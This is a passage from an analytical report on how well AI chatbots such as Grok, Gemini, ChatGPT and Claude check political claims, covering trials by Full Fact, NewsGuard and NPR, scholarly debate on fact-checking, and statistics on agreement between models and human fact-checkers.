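The first column probably makes some models look worse than they are. If Claude had noticed that the Heritage Foundation didn't produce the estimate but still chose 53 percent, the scoring would have counted this as a failure, although an ordinary answer that gave the figure and corrected its source would serve a reader well. The second column is closer to what matters for fact-checking, but it depends on the model's reasoning, which the user may never read. The test was small and in English only, and the researchers caution that it doesn't measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use.

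Even with those limits, the results are worrying for anyone who relies on chatbots to catch false claims. Many false political claims resemble these altered questions because they attach a real number to the wrong source, year or group of people. A model that is excellent at finding facts can still pass over the error if the user doesn't ask about it directly.

### What news questions leave out

Journalists have already reported the answers to factual questions about the news, but they often haven't established whether a political claim is true. *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (Reuters Institute, 2024) tested chatbots on claims that included Labour's election promise of £300 off energy bills. No news story could report whether that was true, because the savings lay in the future. A checker would have to find out where the £300 figure came from, what assumption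 about energy prices it relied on, and whether that assumption was reasonable.

News questions also rarely require a checker to choose between sources that disagree. One BBC Hindi question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's article gave 7 percent, while English shipping sites gave 10 to 12 percent. Models that answered from the English sites were marked wrong, but the test never established which figure was right. A fact-checker would need to know whether the two figures covered the same years and the same kinds of sailor. The researchers accept that many such answers would be defensible as general knowledge, so some of the errors they count are disagreements between sources.

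The test also had no equivalent of a Half True rating, so a model could score full marks without deciding whether a politician had left out something important or whether an accurate number was misleading. High scores on the day's news show that a model can gather some of the material for a fact-check, but its ability to reach a verdict from that material needs a separate test.

### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

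The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested chatbots on claims it was about to check. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to several models just before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. This is close to a direct test of new claims, because the fact-check is nearly the only difference in the evidence available online between the two rounds.

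In the first five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors. Three of the models classified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Grok's answers included the false claims that a fire near Glasgow's main station was an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv and that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the UK of losing its moral compass. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers included the false claim that the far-right commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

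Full Fact hasn't said how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors. The published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover several models. Of the first 33, 27 concern a picture or video that was fake or showed something other than what was claimed. Identifying a fire from a clip takes a different skill from checking a claim about spending, so the trial is weaker evidence about politicians' statements than about viral posts.

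In the second round of questions, after Full Fact's article was online, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected themselves. Grok and one Gemini model also cited Full Fact's fact-checks when they debunked the Hopkins story and an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the same pattern, so the company tests false claims in the month they are spreading, before debunks accumulate.

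Some models repeated errors even after a fact-check was published, so a published fact-check helps only if the model finds it and uses it properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still misdated a video of a protest march. After Full Fact published its article on Mamdani, Grok withdrew the invented remark but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

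Google and OpenAI objected to the trial. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also said the developer channel doesn't reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users get, and that Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

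OpenAI's point about links matters because a model that can't open a post can only guess what the picture shows, and most of the recorded errors involve pictures or videos. A user who uploads the image might get a better answer. However, a model that can't see an image should say so, and several of these models confidently described the image instead.

Google's complaint about old models is only partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact describes as part of Google's latest generation, appears in seven of the 33 entries from before publication, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten for 2.5 Pro. The newer model may have made fewer mistakes, but it still made plenty. Google's retest is weak evidence about new claims because the company ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact-checks were probably already online for Gemini to find. Google could answer the trial more fairly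 by letting fact-checkers test the consumer version of Gemini before they publish.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact has since begun a more systematic project. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then marked by hand the answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, current, balanced and open about its sources, and whether it stayed the same from day to day.

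The chatbots did better than in the trial. They answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. This fits the idea that published evidence matters, since official guidance on voter identification has been online for years.

The mistakes mostly involved rules that change over time or differ from place to place. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave one answer for the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different rules. The correct information was generally public, so the chatbots had failed to find the latest version or to match it to the right place.

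American researchers found similar problems before the midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search features. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR. Claude was wrong on about one in three such questions and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Voting deadlines are among the plainest political facts, and election offices publish them, so an error about them is a failure to use good evidence that is available.

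### Search and foreign propaganda

Web search can make a chatbot more willing to answer without making it more careful. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has regularly asked ten leading chatbots about false stories in circulation. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots repeated the false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and declined to answer 31 percent of the time. In August 2025, when they could search the live web, they repeated the false claims 35 percent of the time and never declined to answer.

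The share of answers that neither gave false information nor declined to respond also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. If these were mostly debunks, search had made chatbots both right and wrong more often, because they now answered questions they used to avoid. Among the questions they answered, the share of false replies still rose, from about 26 to 35 percent.

Some of the bad answers came from sites designed to mislead. The technology news site The Decoder reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented story from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites created to flood the internet with material for AI systems to find. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 but then began citing its posts on a Russian social media platform.

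Chatbots did better in a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. The two organisations wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

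On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories they addressed, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time.

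Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The second objection is fair for some of the answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI wrongly attributed the story to a French magazine, but added that it could find no official confirmation. However, this warning came in the sixth paragraph, and many readers would have stopped before then.

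The chatbots handled these false premises far better than the four models handled Suzgun and colleagues' altered questions. Newer versions and different scoring may explain some of the difference. But NewsGuard had already checked all 15 stories, and some had been circulating for months, so a search could often find reporting that contradicted them. Nobody had written an article correcting the claim that the Heritage Foundation produced the 53 percent estimate, because the researchers had made up that error for the test. The NPR result is therefore encouraging for known propaganda, but it doesn't show how chatbots would handle a false story in its first few hours.

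### What stronger models could fix

A better model could remove many of the errors in these tests. The four models tested on altered questions scored similarly on ordinary ones, but the share of false details they noticed ranged from 36 to 80 percent. Because that range is so wide, developers can probably train models to question a premise more often. A model could also recheck the evidence without being asked. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better response.

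Models can also judge a source without waiting for a fact-checker. NPR's test included a story that millions of people in Taiwan had signed a petition against their president. ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that DeepSeek supported the same story with an article from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, while Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets. A careful model can give a useful answer the day a claim appears by explaining that nobody independent has confirmed it. PolitiFact similarly places the burden of proof on the speaker.

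But showing that a claim is false, rather than just unsupported, takes evidence from outside the model. Caulfield has seen chatbots find the only existing debunk of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarise it in English. That takes skill at searching, but it still depended on someone in Turkey having done the work. Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so chatbots may depend on fact-checkers even when they aren't searching.

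Even published reporting may be unavailable to a model, because some publishers, including the BBC, restrict AI companies' access to their work. In a test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Claude still answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, since other outlets had usually covered the same events. But only one local reporter may be looking into a claim about a town council. If that reporter's newspaper blocks AI companies, or if the council hasn't released its accounts, a stronger model will have nothing more to read than a weaker one.

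## Why some political claims have no settled verdict

Better search and more published records would settle many of the claims that chatbots now get wrong, but not all. A critic may accept every figure in a PolitiFact article and still think the claim it rated Half True deserved Mostly True. Scholars were debating how much of fact-checking involves this kind of disagreement long before people used chatbots for it.

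### A dispute about what fact-checkers can know

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected to fact-checkers' common practices of giving a single verdict to statements that contained several facts and of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened. Uscinski and Butler thought both practices came from the mistaken belief that political facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A checker who believes this will think a politician who interprets the facts differently is lying.

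Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied to critics of fact-checking that they had generalised too far from examples taken from outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. She also complained that they gave no numbers to support some of their criticisms. Her own study found a high level of consistency in fact-checking. She argued that fact-checkers would remain important as long as people deceived the public in unambiguous ways.

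In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy, because checkers with the same political biases would also agree. Uscinski also argued that Amazeen had ignored the difference between facts people can verify and claims they can't, such as claims about the future. Uscinski added that claims about what causes political and economic events are open to dispute.

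Amazeen is right that these criticisms don't discredit fact-checking as a whole. A checker could split up compound statements, stop rating predictions, and still have plenty of misquoted figures and invented events to correct. Her evidence of consistency is less persuasive, because checkers who apply the same rule will usually agree even if the rule is a bad one.

Uscinski overstates the case when he says that bias could explain agreement among fact-checkers "as easily" as access to the truth. If ten checkers with different politics read a budget total off the same page and report the same number, the page explains their agreement better than bias does. Agreement is weaker evidence of the truth when the checkers had to decide what a speaker meant or how much an omission mattered.

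Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, later extended the criticism to academic research. Their argument that nobody would believe an "unambiguously false" claim is too strong, since someone who has never seen the budget can sincerely believe the wrong total. But they also warn that a consensus among fact-checkers may reflect shared biases. A language model could learn those biases from the fact-checkers' verdicts.

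They suggest that researchers describe a claim as disputed by fact-checkers, or as contrary to a scientific consensus, instead of calling it false. This advice would also suit a chatbot, which could tell users that PolitiFact rated a claim Mostly False and explain why, so that they could decide how much weight to give PolitiFact's judgement.

### Six kinds of difficult claim

How much a better model would help depends on what makes the claim difficult.

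A governor can claim to have "cut unemployment by a third" by choosing a flattering starting date. A capable model can calculate the change from every plausible date and identify the one the governor used. It could also look for evidence of how listeners understand such claims, since that is partly a factual question. But if half of them assume one date and half another, someone still has to decide which understanding the verdict should follow.

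A causal claim such as "our tax cut created 200,000 jobs" is harder to check than the employment figures because nobody can observe how many jobs the state would have had without the cut. A better model could find the relevant studies, compare the state with similar ones, and notice if employment began recovering before the cut. Sometimes that will be enough for a firm answer. But when the estimates depend on which states count as similar, the checker has to choose which estimate to accept.

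Causal claims also tend to come with accurate facts. *CoVer* (2026), a paper on conflicting evidence in automated fact-checking, gives the example of a claim with a correct attribution and a false cause. Software can split such a claim and check each part, which partly answers Uscinski and Butler's objection to compound statements, but combining the results into one verdict is still difficult. If there were 200,000 new jobs but the tax cut had little to do with them, someone must decide which part was the speaker's main point.

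Some political claims have no settled verdict because they rest on an undefined standard. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, includes the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. A model could read nearly every government's public statements, which few human checkers would have time to do, but it would still have to decide whether calling for reform counts as openly saying that the council lacks legitimacy.

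Experts in that test agreed only moderately on which claims were true, and some of the AI judge's apparent mistakes were defensible. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. For 60 percent of them, the AI was right or the claim had an identifiable ambiguity. One of these claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

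Suppose a senator predicts that ten million people will lose their health insurance because of a bill. AI systems are now good at forecasting, and a strong model could examine the official forecasts and estimate the probability. But a 70 percent chance doesn't make the claim true or false, so a checker has to decide how likely something must be before a politician can fairly state it as a certainty. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't necessarily settle the rating, because PolitiFact judges a statement by what people knew when the speaker made it.

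**A true statement can mislead by omission.** A mayor might boast of hiring 100 police officers without mentioning that 150 left. A model with good search could find the missing number, but deciding whether the omission changes the overall impression takes judgement, and inferring a motive takes more. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes OmiGraph, a system that compares a text with related news to infer what the writer left out and why. In an example about Chicago and immigration, it concluded that the omission was meant "to obscure the context of the city's stance".

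Some claims have no settled verdict because the evidence is secret or doesn't exist. A model can't read a classified briefing that nobody has leaked, although it may notice that several news reports about the briefing rely on the same anonymous source. The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof. PolitiFact expected Harry Reid to prove his claim about Mitt Romney's taxes and rated it "Pants on Fire", but a checker with a different rule could have called it unproven.

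Some claims have no settled verdict because nobody has done the research. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit, using summaries of ten clinical trials for each claim. One post asked whether grapefruit interferes with certain epilepsy drugs, which no trial had tested. In the final round of five claims, all the experts agreed that the summaries for three claims contained nothing relevant. For the other two, only half of the judgements were that nothing was relevant. The numbers are tiny, but they show that experts can disagree even about whether they have any relevant evidence.

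### Models that see both sides and pick one

A capable model might at least recognise a claim with no simple answer and tell the user. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 150 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of real claims. Annotators had labelled the evidence for each of these claims as conflicting or cherry-picked. The models received that evidence, so they didn't need to search. They could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

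The prompt included an instruction not to force a mixed case to one side, along with three worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on 29 percent of the claims, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 30 percent. When the prompt listed the four labels without this guidance, the rates for all four models in the test rose to between 59 and 64 percent.

Xu then gave each model the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 found material on both sides for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict, and quoted evidence from each side. More searching wouldn't fix these verdicts, because the models already had the conflicting evidence and could identify the conflict.

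The test probably overstates the problem somewhat. Xu turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A fact-checker could reasonably call the claim false and mention the exception.

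### Mike Pence's comparison

One of the PolitiFact claims that DeVerna and colleagues list as examples combines several of these difficulties. In June 2023, a year after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion, Pence said that US abortion law was "more aligned with China and North Korea than with Western nations in Europe". Putterman (2023), in *Are US abortion laws really more like China and North Korea*, explains why PolitiFact rated this Mostly False.

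Much of the comparison can be checked. Many European countries, including France and Germany, limited elective abortion to the first 12 to 15 weeks. Six US states, including Colorado and Oregon, didn't explicitly prohibit it at any stage. California and New York allowed it until the fetus could survive outside the womb, at about 24 weeks, as did the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Twenty-five US states had banned abortion or tightened their restrictions.

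North Korea's law is much harder to establish. A criminal code from 1950 allowed abortion "for important reasons". Radio Free Asia reported that in 2015 the authorities began ordering doctors to stop performing abortions, and a South Korean research institute wrote in 2022 that the law allowed them only to protect the mother. Pence's campaign said that, "based on available reports", the country had no restrictions. A better model could find and translate more sources, but it couldn't consult current rules that the North Korean government hasn't published.

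The verdict also depends on what Pence was comparing. PolitiFact rated only the claim as a whole, so the last column below shows how its definitions would apply to each reading.

| What Pence could have meant | What the evidence shows | Verdict it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits in the most permissive US states | Later than in many European countries, but similar to the Dutch and British limits in some states; North Korea's current law is unclear | Half True |
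| Abortion law across the United States | No single law, and half of the states had banned abortion or tightened restrictions | Mostly False or False |
| Access to abortion, including cost and exceptions | Many European countries fund abortion and allow it later for reasons such as mental health or low income | Mostly False or False |
| How governments treat women who are pregnant | China and North Korea have forced women to have abortions, which US law does not allow | False or Pants on Fire |

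The best support for the time-limit reading comes from older figures. According to Jewish World Review's *Seven out of 198 nations allow elective abortions after 20 weeks*, a review of national laws found 59 countries that allowed elective abortion. Only seven allowed it after 20 weeks, including the United States, China and North Korea. But the seven also included the Netherlands, and the review predates the Supreme Court's decision and the recent reports about North Korea.

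PolitiFact has been more generous when a speaker named the standard. In 2013 it gave a Half True to claims that only four countries allowed abortion after five months of pregnancy, although it counted six. But even a precise standard can leave room for argument. In 2021 Tate Reeves, the governor of Mississippi, said that 39 of 42 European countries had stricter abortion laws than his state. Greenberg (2021), in *Fact-check*, found about 13 with time limits clearly shorter than Mississippi's 15 weeks. At least 15 countries made exceptions that extended their limits by many weeks, so the count depended on how one treated them. PolitiFact rated that claim Half True as well.

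Pence's words suggest he meant time limits. In the same speech, he called for a national ban on abortion after 15 weeks. When he repeated the comparison in 2024, he mentioned the 15-week limit immediately afterward, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump has betrayed the pro life movement* (2024). On that reading, PolitiFact was harsh to count forced abortions against him. But Pence spoke of US law in general, and few people would choose North Korea for a neutral comparison of time limits. Readers who accept every fact in PolitiFact's article could still disagree about how much weight each point deserves.

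A full answer without a single label might read like this:

> Some US states allow elective abortion much later than many European countries do. In 2023, France and Germany had limits between 12 and 15 weeks, while six states had no explicit limit. But the Netherlands and the UK allowed abortion until about 24 weeks, as California did, and half of US states had banned it or tightened their rules. Many European countries also pay for abortions and make broad exceptions to their limits. Abortion was still widely available in China, though the government had begun to discourage it. North Korea's law is unclear, and recent reports suggest it bans most abortions. Both governments have forced women to have abortions, which US law does not allow. Pence had a point if he meant that some states have later limits than much of Europe, but his comparison was misleading as a description of American law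 as a whole.

This answer still contains conclusions, but each one depends on a particular reading. People who focus on time limits and people who care more about access could both use it.

### Verdicts or explanations

Supporters of the capability view can reply that claims like Pence's are a minority. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that X users asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok rated 40 percent true, 38 percent false and 20 percent mixed, and declined to judge the rest. If those figures are a good guide, nearly four in five of the posts had a fairly clear answer.

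They are only a rough guide, because they are based on Grok's answers rather than on what was true. Xu's results suggest that models often give a firm verdict when the evidence is mixed. But some of Grok's mixed answers may have been too cautious. When Wack and Warren gave a sample of those posts to a search model from Perplexity, it judged 100 of the 167 claims it could resolve to be accurate.

The posts also covered topics from sport to war, and politicians' statements may be harder to judge. PolitiFact had given 45 percent of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' sample one of its three middle verdicts. This suggests that difficult claims make up a larger share of professional political fact-checking than of everyday questions to Grok. It doesn't show that 45 percent of the claims were contested, because many of them may have had a clear answer that was more complicated than true or false.

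For the contested claims that remain, a better model could set out the possible readings and the evidence for each reading. Saju and colleagues note that fact-checkers sometimes publish a long justification instead of a single verdict. Even when PolitiFact gives a rating, most of the article is explanation. A model that explains contested claims well therefore does a large part of a fact-checker's job.

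Joseph and colleagues would go further and make fact-checking a conversation. One Reddit user in their study wrote that herbs were "proven" to help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, while others thought it meant skipping periods. A chatbot could ask the user which they meant. That wouldn't work as well for a politician's speech, because the user often doesn't know what the politician meant either. But the chatbot could ask whether the user cares about time limits on abortion or access to it, and answer accordingly.

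When a model explains a plainly false claim by offering several readings of it, the claim looks more respectable than it is, and people who want a quick answer may stop reading before the correction. Explaining still requires judgement, because the model has to choose which readings to include and which to put first. A politically slanted model could mislead readers through those choices even if all its facts were correct.

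An explanation is therefore the right response to some claims but not others. If a senator misquotes a budget total, a model that discusses possible interpretations instead of correcting the number has failed. For Pence's comparison, the explanation is more useful than any of PolitiFact's six labels. A reliable fact-checker must tell these cases apart, and a test that scores only labels can't measure whether a model is getting better at this.

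## How often models agree with professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree, so a model that agrees with one of them on 60 percent of claims might be doing badly, or it might be doing about as well as another fact-checker would. To tell which, researchers need to know how often two fact-checkers give the same verdict on the same claim.

### How often fact-checkers agree with one another

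In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time on 100 posts from X that users had asked chatbots to check. For a later version of the study, they hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that these three agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, much more than the one third expected if they had picked labels at random.

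Those people were rating the same posts, but fact-checkers' published verdicts are harder to compare because two organisations often check similar claims instead of the same one. Suppose a governor says crime fell last year, and a week later says it has fallen every year since the election. One organisation checks the first statement and calls it true, and another checks the second and calls it false. Both can be right, but a program that matches claims by their wording might count the verdicts as conflicting.

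Different rating scales and neighbouring labels, such as False and Pants on Fire, can also create apparent conflicts. A small exercise by Wack and Warren shows how much the middle labels matter. Two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded whether Grok had called the post true or false, given a mixed answer, or declined to judge. They didn't have to decide whether Grok was right, but they still agreed on only 84 percent of the replies. They agreed on 99 percent of the 72 replies that both had put down as true or false. Nearly all their disagreements were about when a qualified answer counted as mixed.

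Agreement also depends on which claims people check. Wack and Warren found that only 8 percent of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations had a verdict of true. Grok's definite verdicts on X users' requests, by contrast, were split almost evenly between true and false. Two checkers would therefore agree fairly often on a typical fact-checking archive just by calling most claims false. The posts that Renault and colleagues used are closer to what people ask chatbots about, so their figures are a better guide to everyday use.

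Most tests on PolitiFact's archive lack a human baseline of this kind. The people who labelled claims for Shukla and colleagues read PolitiFact's own reporting, so their close agreement with its verdicts doesn't show how often a second team of reporters, investigating the claims from scratch, would choose the same verdict out of the six.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok typically answered a request to check a post on X in about a minute. Renault and colleagues counted 1.56 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or roughly 6,500 a day. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 1.67 million. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of users a day were asking Grok by March 2026.

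Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that users asked it to verify something in 18 percent of their messages. Politics was the most common subject, at 38 percent of exchanges. Renault and colleagues put fact-checks at 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots, though they counted only English requests.

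The table shows how often Grok agreed with the human fact-checkers in the two versions of the study.

| | Early version, February 2026 | Later version, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Fact-checkers agreeing with one another | 64.0 percent | 59.3 percent |
| Grok agreeing with a fact-checker | 54.5 percent | 57.9 percent |

In the paper's early version, Perplexity's chatbot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7 percent of the time, and both it and Grok fell significantly short of the human rate on those 100 posts. In the later version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, Grok was only 1.4 points behind the human rate.

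The gap shrank by about 8 points, but more than half of that change (4.7 points) came from fact-checkers agreeing with one another less often on the larger set of posts. Grok's own rise of 3.4 points could easily be chance with so few posts. Wack and Warren identify the model behind the later figure as Grok-3, from February 2025, so it isn't a result for a newer system.

Some evidence suggests that a newer model did better. In the early version, Renault and colleagues also tested Grok models through the programming interface for developers, and the models' agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the human rate. Rand, one of the three researchers, wrote on Bluesky that Grok-4 reached 64 percent this way, the same as the fact-checkers.

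The newer model may not account for all of that gain. The chatbot on X answered soon after each request, when there may have been little reporting to draw on. The researchers gave Grok-4 the same posts later, so if it searched the web, it could have found articles published after the chatbot replied. They may also have worded their questions differently from X users. In a sample of 100 posts, rates that are "not significantly different" could still differ by several points in either direction. Grok-4 also dates from 2025, so none of these rates describes the models of December 2026.

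The two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, agreed with each other less often than they agreed with the fact-checkers. They gave the same verdict on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent, one called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, at least one of them gave an answer in between.

### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

A model can agree with experts much more often than they agree with one another, even if it is no better informed than they are.

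Imagine putting a claim to a large group of experts, and let p_k be the share of them who would give verdict k. If two experts are picked at random, the chance that both give verdict k is p_k times p_k. Adding this up over all the verdicts gives the chance that they agree:

agreement between two experts = Σ p_k²

Now take a model that always gives the commonest verdict. It agrees with a randomly chosen expert whenever that expert is in the largest group:

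agreement between the model and an expert = max p_k

If 80 percent of experts would call a claim false and 20 percent would call it true, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always labels the claim false agrees with a randomly chosen expert with probability 0.80, because it never gives the minority answer.

| How experts divide on a claim | Two experts agree | Commonest verdict matches an expert |
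|---|---|---|
| 100 percent for one verdict | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 80 and 20 percent | 68 percent | 80 percent |
| 60 and 40 percent | 52 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 and 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 40, 30 and 30 percent | 34 percent | 40 percent |

The last column is never lower than the one before it. Each term in Σ p_k² is a share multiplied by itself. If we replace one of the two factors in each term with the largest share, no term gets smaller, and the new total is max p_k because the shares add up to 1.

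The same reasoning gives a range for the best possible score on the 188 posts, where fact-checkers agreed 59.3 percent of the time. The best possible score would be about 59 percent if the experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every post, because a model that always gave the most common verdict would match an expert no more often than another expert would. It would be about 75 percent if one verdict had about 75 percent support on every post and the other two labels shared the rest equally. Two experts would still agree about 59 percent of the time, but a model that always gave the most common verdict would match them 75 percent of the time. Grok-3's score of 57.9 percent could therefore be almost as good as possible, or about 17 points short. Hiring more fact-checkers per post would narrow the range by showing how opinion divided on each one.

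A model can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be less reliable. Suppose a test has 50 plain claims, on which all experts agree, and 50 contested ones, on which they split 60 to 40. Two experts would agree on all the plain claims and 26 of the contested ones, for a total of 76. A model that always gives the most common verdict on the contested claims would match an expert on 30 of them. It could then get four plain claims wrong, which no expert would, and still score 76.

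A model that beat the human rate would be good at predicting the usual verdict, which is often right, but it would not necessarily be more accurate than the experts. If most fact-checkers share a mistaken assumption, as Uscinski warned they might, a model that has learned the same assumption will score better than one that correctly rejects it.

An agreement rate near that between human fact-checkers shows that a model's verdicts, taken as a whole, are about as close to a professional's as another professional's would be. That is a real achievement for a system that answers in a minute, and it makes a 58 percent score look much less like failure. Researchers could learn more by reporting separate results for the posts on which all the fact-checkers agreed. A reliable model should get nearly all of those right, and differences of opinion could not easily explain any shortfall.

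### What happens when one model checks another

Hiring fact-checkers is expensive, so Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model with web search to check Grok's verdicts. They drew 600 requests from early 2026, 200 each with verdicts of "true," "false" and "mixed." The Perplexity model judged whether each post's central claim was accurate, without seeing Grok's answer. It agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones.

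These rates look far better than the 52.6 percent agreement that Renault and colleagues found between the two companies' chatbots, but most of the difference comes from how Wack and Warren counted the results. They left out the posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve and calculated the rates only for Grok's definite verdicts. They also told Perplexity to ignore loose wording, rounded figures and missing context if the main point was correct.

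Their published counts allow a rough comparison on equal terms.

| Grok's verdict | Perplexity judged accurate | Perplexity judged inaccurate | Mixed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (200) | 149 | 28 | 23 |
| False (200) | 36 | 142 | 22 |
| Mixed (200) | 100 | 67 | 33 |

If we count every request and weight each row by how often Grok gives that verdict on X, the two models gave the same verdict about 58 percent of the time and flatly contradicted each other about 13 percent. Renault and colleagues found similar rates, 53 and 14 percent, with posts from 2025. The two studies give no sign that the chatbots had become much more consistent by early 2026.

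Wack and Warren acknowledge that their rates overstate accuracy when Grok and Perplexity are wrong in the same direction.

Some apparent conflicts are not disagreements about facts. In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots with Community Notes, X's system for users to add corrections to posts. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the chatbots rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. These ratings are not necessarily errors, because a post can be true and misleading at once.

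Wack and Warren examined this using 171 notes that X had displayed on posts Grok called true. In 57 percent of cases, the note said that the central claim was false, so either Grok or the note was wrong. In 37 percent, the note accepted or did not dispute the central claim but objected to something else, such as the framing, an omission or an outdated detail. One such note began by saying that "the core story is true". A language model sorted the notes and nobody checked its work, so these percentages are approximate. Still, they suggest that a simple true-or-false comparison would exaggerate how often Grok gets the facts wrong.

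### Notes that people of differing views rate

Community Notes also offers a way to test AI fact-checking without an expert verdict. Volunteers write short notes with sources and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to enter AI programs that write notes. X marks these notes as AI-written, and the same volunteers rate them.

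For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built one of these programs and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, decided whether it had enough evidence, wrote a note and put it through quality checks. It posted 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
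| Displayed on X as helpful | 13.1 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1 percent | 4.1 percent |

X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, but the AI notes were at a disadvantage because they were usually written later. The program received a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then people had usually written their own notes. Late notes get fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

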